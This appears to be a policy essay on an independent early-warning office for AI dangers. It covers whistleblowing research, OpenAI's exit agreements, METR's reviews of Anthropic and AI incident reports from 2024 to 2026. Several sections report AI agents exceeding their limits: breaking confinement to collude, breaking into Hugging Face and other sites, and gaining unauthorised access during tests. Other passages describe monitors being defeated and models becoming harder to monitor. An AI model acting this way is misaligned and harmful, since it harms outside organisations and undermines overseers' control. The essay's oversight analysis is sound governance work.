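Butler and colleagues found that rewards significantly increased reporting. The prospect of smiles and frowns from the public increased reporting when the public knew about the harm and reduced it when they did not. Employees seem to have expected gratitude from people who knew about the harm and disapproval from people who did not.

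Most AI dangers that insiders notice during testing have not yet hurt anyone, and the public may not understand them. An engineer named in the press could easily look like a disgruntled employee. The experiment therefore supports keeping sources confidential. It also gives the office a reason to explain dangers publicly once that is safe, because a better-informed public might make other engineers more willing to report.

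Whistleblowing was much easier in the game than it would be at an AI laboratory. Participants risked $2.50 rather than their careers, and they all stayed anonymous, even those whom the public could judge. Employees also knew that they would be reporting a real violation and that a report would lead to a penalty. An engineer often can't be sure of either, so the experiment is a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size.

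Evidence from real fraud cases also suggests that rewards encourage reporting. Butler and colleagues cite research on large American companies which found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in industries where they could legally receive a reward, and 14% elsewhere. The industries differed in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. American programmes can pay whistleblowers from the money the government recovers, but an early warning office that could not impose fines would need a separate budget for rewards.

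Some researchers might also dislike being paid to report colleagues. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that "prosocial" rewards, which benefit others instead of the whistleblower, made people more likely to report and motivated them no less than cash did. An office could offer a donation in the source's honour without publishing their name.

Money does not repair a source's relationships at work, though. *Who Gets Stitches?* (Sommerfeldt, 2025) studies how rewards and identity protection affect people's willingness to work with others afterwards. On a small team, hiding the source's name may spread suspicion to everyone. The office could reduce this risk by routinely interviewing every member of a testing team, so that talking to it would not single anyone out.

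Legal protection can also have side effects. In *Whistle-Blower Protection*, an experiment by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, protection that was easy to obtain led to more true reports and more false ones. The false reports gave participants playing prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. The problem was smaller when protection depended on the facts and not just on the employee's belief. But AI testers often cannot prove that a model is dangerous, so the office could protect anyone who reports in good faith and require solid evidence only before it warns a laboratory. It would need enough staff to check the extra reports.

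## What happened to AI warnings from 2024 to 2026

Several AI laboratories have now received warnings that threatened a valuable product, and enough has become public to reconstruct who knew about each problem, who was told privately, when the public found out and what changed. These cases show how managers respond in that situation, which experiments cannot do. They are still weaker evidence than an experiment, because journalists, regulators and campaigners often put pressure on a company at the same time.

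### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused. AIWI puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth.

OpenAI's managers knew the terms because some of them had signed the paperwork. Employees who were leaving had also objected in private. Documents that Kelsey Piper published in Vox showed that OpenAI gave some departing employees seven days to sign and resisted when they asked for more time to see a lawyer.

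Piper's first article appeared on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's equity, and that the company had never carried it out. Within a week of the article, OpenAI had dropped the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity. It also released former employees from their agreements not to criticise the company, except where the company had agreed not to criticise them.

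Publicity worked here after private objections had failed, but the change was easy for OpenAI to make. If it had never cancelled anyone's equity, it lost little by giving up the power to do so, and keeping that power would have made recruiting harder. The case is much weaker evidence of how a laboratory would respond to a public demand to delay a model.

An independent office could have asked OpenAI's board for the exit paperwork as soon as one departing employee complained, without revealing who it was. The board might well have corrected the paperwork quietly, but a quiet correction could have helped only people who left later. AIWI cites a LessWrong post which estimated that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. The rest may have known and said nothing, since OpenAI had told former staff that they were free. Still,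 an office that negotiates such a correction must make sure everyone affected hears about it, because people can't act on a release they don't know about.

### How the Hugging Face break-in became public

According to Koch, Turner and Scorah, Hugging Face announced in July 2026 that somebody had broken into its systems, and OpenAI disclosed only afterwards that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's staff could not have reported the break-in during its first days because they did not know about it.

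OpenAI's staff may have had something to report earlier, though. Koch and his co-authors say that OpenAI had already caught the agents breaking out of their confinement to collude, and still did not monitor their reasoning. If that is right, an early warning office could have done the most good then, before there was any victim. An engineer could have told the office that the agents were getting around their restrictions, and the office could have asked OpenAI to pause the test until someone was watching the agents.

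Once the attack had started, the office would have needed a report from the victim, Hugging Face, but no whistleblower. Hugging Face could have reported that unidentified agents were in its systems, and the office could have asked every laboratory that day to check whether the agents were theirs.

After the publicity, OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August, and its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September, according to METR's *Updates* page. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI probably would not have faced this much scrutiny if Hugging Face had agreed to keep quiet.

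### The incidents that came out later

OpenAI was slower to disclose some incidents that no victim had announced. On 4 September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki. They had been active there since the spring, and the company's leaders had known for weeks. Later that month the New York Times reported incidents involving an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. Koch and his co-authors say that outside investigators found at least one incident before OpenAI disclosed it, and that the company refused to tell members of Congress about others. Altman responded to complaints about the delays by saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

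OpenAI did tell a regulator about the wiki. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report, but neither the Commission nor OpenAI would say when (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). If OpenAI filed in August, it warned the regulator privately before the newspapers covered the wiki, but if it filed on 5 September, it was responding to bad press. An early warning office could prevent this uncertainty without helping attackers by publishing the date of each report it receives.

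Hennis also doubts that the law required a report, since nobody had died and no critical infrastructure had stopped working. OpenAI may have reported the wiki as a precaution, yet it filed no formal report on RubyGems, so companies do not seem to agree on what they must report. The EU's Code of Practice, voluntary guidance that OpenAI signed in 2025, tries to make reporting easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Under the code, companies should also consider near misses when they reassess their risks, although the AI Act never mentions them. Companies that follow the code should therefore already have the records that an early warning office would most want.

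On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The scan missed some transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts to give to METR, and found a fourth incident from January.

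Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude reviewed. The company found no other incident as serious and says it has notified everyone affected.

Nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about the January incident for about seven months, and a promise of confidentiality can't get people to report what they haven't noticed. Anthropic found the incident because an outsider had asked for records. After the first report from any laboratory, an office could ask all the others to search their logs for similar incidents, then have its own staff read a random sample of the logs. The staff check matters because Anthropic relied on Claude to look for Claude's misbehaviour.

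All four incidents happened in tests that the same outside partner had built and that were mistakenly connected to the internet. An office that heard about one of them could have asked who else used that partner. A laboratory investigating alone cannot easily do this without telling its competitors.

### The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission began with talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already under way on 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against the two companies took effect the next day. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews reporting cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

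Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the requests in a speech on 14 October without naming the companies. They covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. By late November the Commission had sent more questions, including one about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk. That danger has not yet caused a known incident. It is unusual for a regulator to ask about a danger this early, and doing so is close to what an early warning office would do.

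On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. A company that breaks the AI Act's rules can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Act exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

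This follows the enforcement pyramid quite closely, from conversation to formal questions to the prospect of a fine. The first step produced too few documents, and the Commission needed its new powers to ask again. It has also taken the Commission four months to get to the point where it might open an investigation, and both laboratories have released new models in that time. An early warning office could have moved faster, because it would only have needed to find out whether the companies had fixed the problem.

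The regulator's questions all followed news reports or the companies' own disclosures, so they show how it handles a public incident but not whether it would have questioned the companies as hard about a secret one.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has had more confidential access to laboratories than any other outside body whose work is publicly documented. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the danger from its own models. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. Despite this public criticism, Anthropic gave METR much greater access that August.

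The next review, published on 20 October, was Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read the internal version, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

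Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. After hearing the company's comments, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology, but did not change its conclusions. The outcome was good, but the terms were poor, because the public might never have known the review existed if Anthropic had vetoed it.

The third review had better terms but a more frustrating result. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

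Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether the missing material mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence that they could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it removed the details because they could speed up other AI developers.

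The public therefore received the conclusion but only part of the evidence behind it. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was much less certain of that figure and would not have been surprised by one as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. One measure fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when the evaluators included other companies' models. Outsiders can compare these figures, but they cannot check how the hidden evidence should change them.

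Anthropic's reason for the cuts is plausible, since details of a faster way to do AI research would help careless rivals too. The cuts also protect its commercial lead. Anthropic alone decided what to delete, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive influenced a particular deletion. By contrast, the companies hid nothing important to the conclusions of METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, except where the report noted otherwise. An independent office could let a reader with no stake in any laboratory decide which deletions were necessary.

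### A warning that was stronger in private

METR's access revealed that the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differed. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but conceded that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

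Both versions were defensible, but the private one left a reader much less sure that Anthropic was below the threshold its safety policy sets for research sped up by AI. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. They also thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

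Five days later, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that METR's review helped prompt the declaration. But Anthropic had a strong reason to be careful in that filing whatever METR thought, because companies can be sued for misleading investors. Outsiders also don't know what METR had told the company privately during the previous three months.

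This is still a better result than the UN's in Sri Lanka, where an official softened the casualty figures and almost nobody could compare his version with the original. METR could read both versions and was free to tell the public that they differed.

### Whether METR can be called independent

Some critics think METR is too close to the companies to be a check on them. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier laboratory give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared this to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that its people have social ties to the laboratories, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR acknowledges the social ties and that it works from a shared research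 centre that also hosts laboratory employees.

The published reviews are evidence against the charge that METR is lenient. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's analysis, and a captured reviewer would probably not have pointed out the missing evidence. The objection that METR lacks authority is stronger, because METR reviews Anthropic at the company's invitation, while a bank cannot ask Federal Reserve examiners to leave. Anthropic has so far tolerated METR's criticism, but METR agreed with its main conclusions about risk. Nobody knows what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that a model the company was about to release was dangerous.

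METR's experience also suggests that a warning office would have to spend money on security. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. An office that held several laboratories' secrets would be a more attractive target than any single laboratory.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

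Evaluators depend on employees who answer their questions. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed one such employee, Tomek Korbak, along with two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak had been a contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was being dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR but gave no details, and that talking to METR was his job.

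The other two cases are different. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. According to Koch and his co-authors, Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of a fault in OpenAI's systems and reported it within minutes. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

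OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", that an investigation found the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its work requires a high degree of trust. The company may well be right about some of this. A laboratory has to be able to dismiss people who leak, and it may not be able to describe what they shared without repeating the leak. But neither side's account is neutral, and OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to judge.

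The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's own safety oversight groups and posted it publicly. They said the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. Even an employee who believes OpenAI's account would struggle to know what is now safe to tell an evaluator.

A court would have to decide whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the employees, but an independent office could have made the dispute much easier to settle. If the office had agreed in writing what each evaluator was allowed to ask for, and kept a copy of what employees supplied, a judge could now compare Korbak's messages with the agreement. Employees would also have known the limits beforehand. METR's work with OpenAI continued after the dismissals, and on 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of the company's system for monitoring its own agents.

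Employees who distrust both their managers and official channels can go to journalists. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI and technology companies anonymously told journalists about their concerns, six of them about OpenAI. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies for their side. In one case, from April 2025, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety tests of its main models from months to days. In another, OpenAI's security team had reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories based on leaks with staff messages and documents to find out who had access. If a company can search its own files this way, it can easily find a source who passes on a distinctive document, so an early warning office should avoid quoting from such a document when it contacts the laboratory.

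### The US testing centre

The US government could use its own testers instead of depending on a laboratory's invitation. They work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, on a budget of $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of what the center's British counterpart receives. METR, a private charity, raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

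CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. The centre stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

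Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the government had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry.

Others argue, with some reason, that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The High Commissioner on National Minorities achieved most when the EU's power backed his advice, and a laboratory can easily ignore a centre this small. A finding that goes straight to the president's staff may get a response in days.

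The end of publication is a bigger problem than closeness to the White House. While CAISSI published its tests, outsiders could notice if its findings became suspiciously mild or if an alarming one led to no action. Now they would have to rely on leaks. A well-designed office could brief the White House first, then publish a version without dangerous details a fixed number of weeks later. But without a secure budget and a director protected from dismissal, it would lose its access once its findings became unwelcome.

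### Weaknesses in cryptography

The strongest case for private warning came at the end of this period. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before they told the public. In their joint statement of 5 December 2026, the companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

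The warning led to action before the public heard of it. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, had confirmed the discovery was new and valid. Both laboratories brought forward their own moves to the first half of 2027.

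This case met every condition for keeping a warning private. A full account could have helped attackers everywhere, and defenders need months or years to replace cryptography built into so many products. The government had both the expertise to check the claim and the authority to start the repair. The laboratories also had no reason to hide the problem, because they had not caused it and the discovery showed how capable their models were, so we can learn very little from this case about whether they would report their own failures as promptly.

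The announcement also shows the limits of withholding findings once people know they exist. Bitcoin's price fell sharply afterwards. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance, but the companies had not said so. A warning office could have prepared a list of common systems that were safe, provided that attackers could not use it to work out which systems were vulnerable.

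An office could have helped more with deciding who hears a warning first. The NSA defends American networks and also spies on foreign ones, so it may be tempted to exploit a weakness for a while before fixing it. There is no sign that it did so here, and its public call to speed up suggests the opposite. But a laboratory that tells only one government has to trust that government's motives. An independent office could warn several allied governments on the same day and record when each received the warning, so that auditors could later check how long each took to act.

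The discovery was also a warning about what AI models can do. Other laboratories may soon have models that can find the same weaknesses, and some may have freely downloadable weights. An office could privately ask every developer to test for this ability before releasing a model, without explaining to the whole industry what to look for.

### The public statement against Anthropic

Critics had taken the opposite approach two and a half weeks earlier, on 18 November, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". The signers complained that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web listed Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signers, who ranged from safety researchers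 to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The statement named Anthropic but revealed no hidden danger. It drew on the company's public conduct, so confidentiality would have protected nobody, and Anthropic's managers would have learned nothing new from a private letter with the same contents. The statement needed an audience that could penalise the company, and it appeared shortly before a planned share sale, when investors and the press were paying attention.

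Anthropic had apparently announced no policy change in response by early December. Less than three weeks is a short time to reverse a strategy, and the critics were asking for something very expensive. Tingley and Tomz found that criticism hurts most when a promise is half kept, so the statement could still damage Anthropic, which has long presented itself as unusually careful. But employees may easily dismiss a statement whose signers disagree about whether AI should slow down.

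In its review of Anthropic that month, METR asked for much less. It challenged one claim with figures from the company's own files, and Anthropic revised its position within days, though the review may not have been the only reason. An early warning office could have helped the signers by establishing particular facts, such as whether Anthropic had delayed any model for safety reasons since dropping its commitments. Readers could then have judged the company on its conduct, and Anthropic would have had something specific to correct.

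### What the known cases leave out

| Case | Who knew first | Who learned in private | How the public learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements, 2024 | OpenAI's managers and leavers | No outside authority, as far as is known | A former employee and Vox | OpenAI dropped the terms within a week |
| Hugging Face break-in | The victim | Unclear | The victim's announcement | An outside investigation, a lawsuit and questions from the EU |
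| German wiki | OpenAI's leaders knew for weeks | The European Commission, on an undisclosed date | Reuters | The Commission examined OpenAI's report |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Nobody at Anthropic, apparently, until it searched its logs | The affected organisations | Anthropic's own announcements | A much wider search |
| Speed of Anthropic's research | Anthropic | METR | METR's reviews, with most of the key evidence removed | Anthropic said it had met its threshold |
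| Weaknesses in cryptography | Anthropic and OpenAI | The US government, then Britain's | A joint statement without details | Faster moves to newer standards |

Only cases that become public can be included here, so these cases don't show that laboratories change only when the public is watching. If Anthropic and OpenAI had let governments replace the weak cryptography without ever making a statement, the best example of a private warning would be missing, and nearly all the remaining cases would seem to favor publicity.

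Collections of whistleblowers' stories have the same bias. AIWI describes six named whistleblowers and reports that all six tried internal channels first and that some change at the company followed each time. It chose these cases from more than 70 it had reviewed, using public sources. These six cases would not include engineers who had no reason to contact a journalist because their manager listened right away, or engineers who gave up after their manager refused.

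METR's tests of monitoring systems offer a rare view of private warnings before an accident. In March, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR and someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, ran a test at OpenAI and also found weaknesses. METR told the public that the weaknesses existed. A warning office could do the same, then check again a few months later and report how many the laboratory had fixed.
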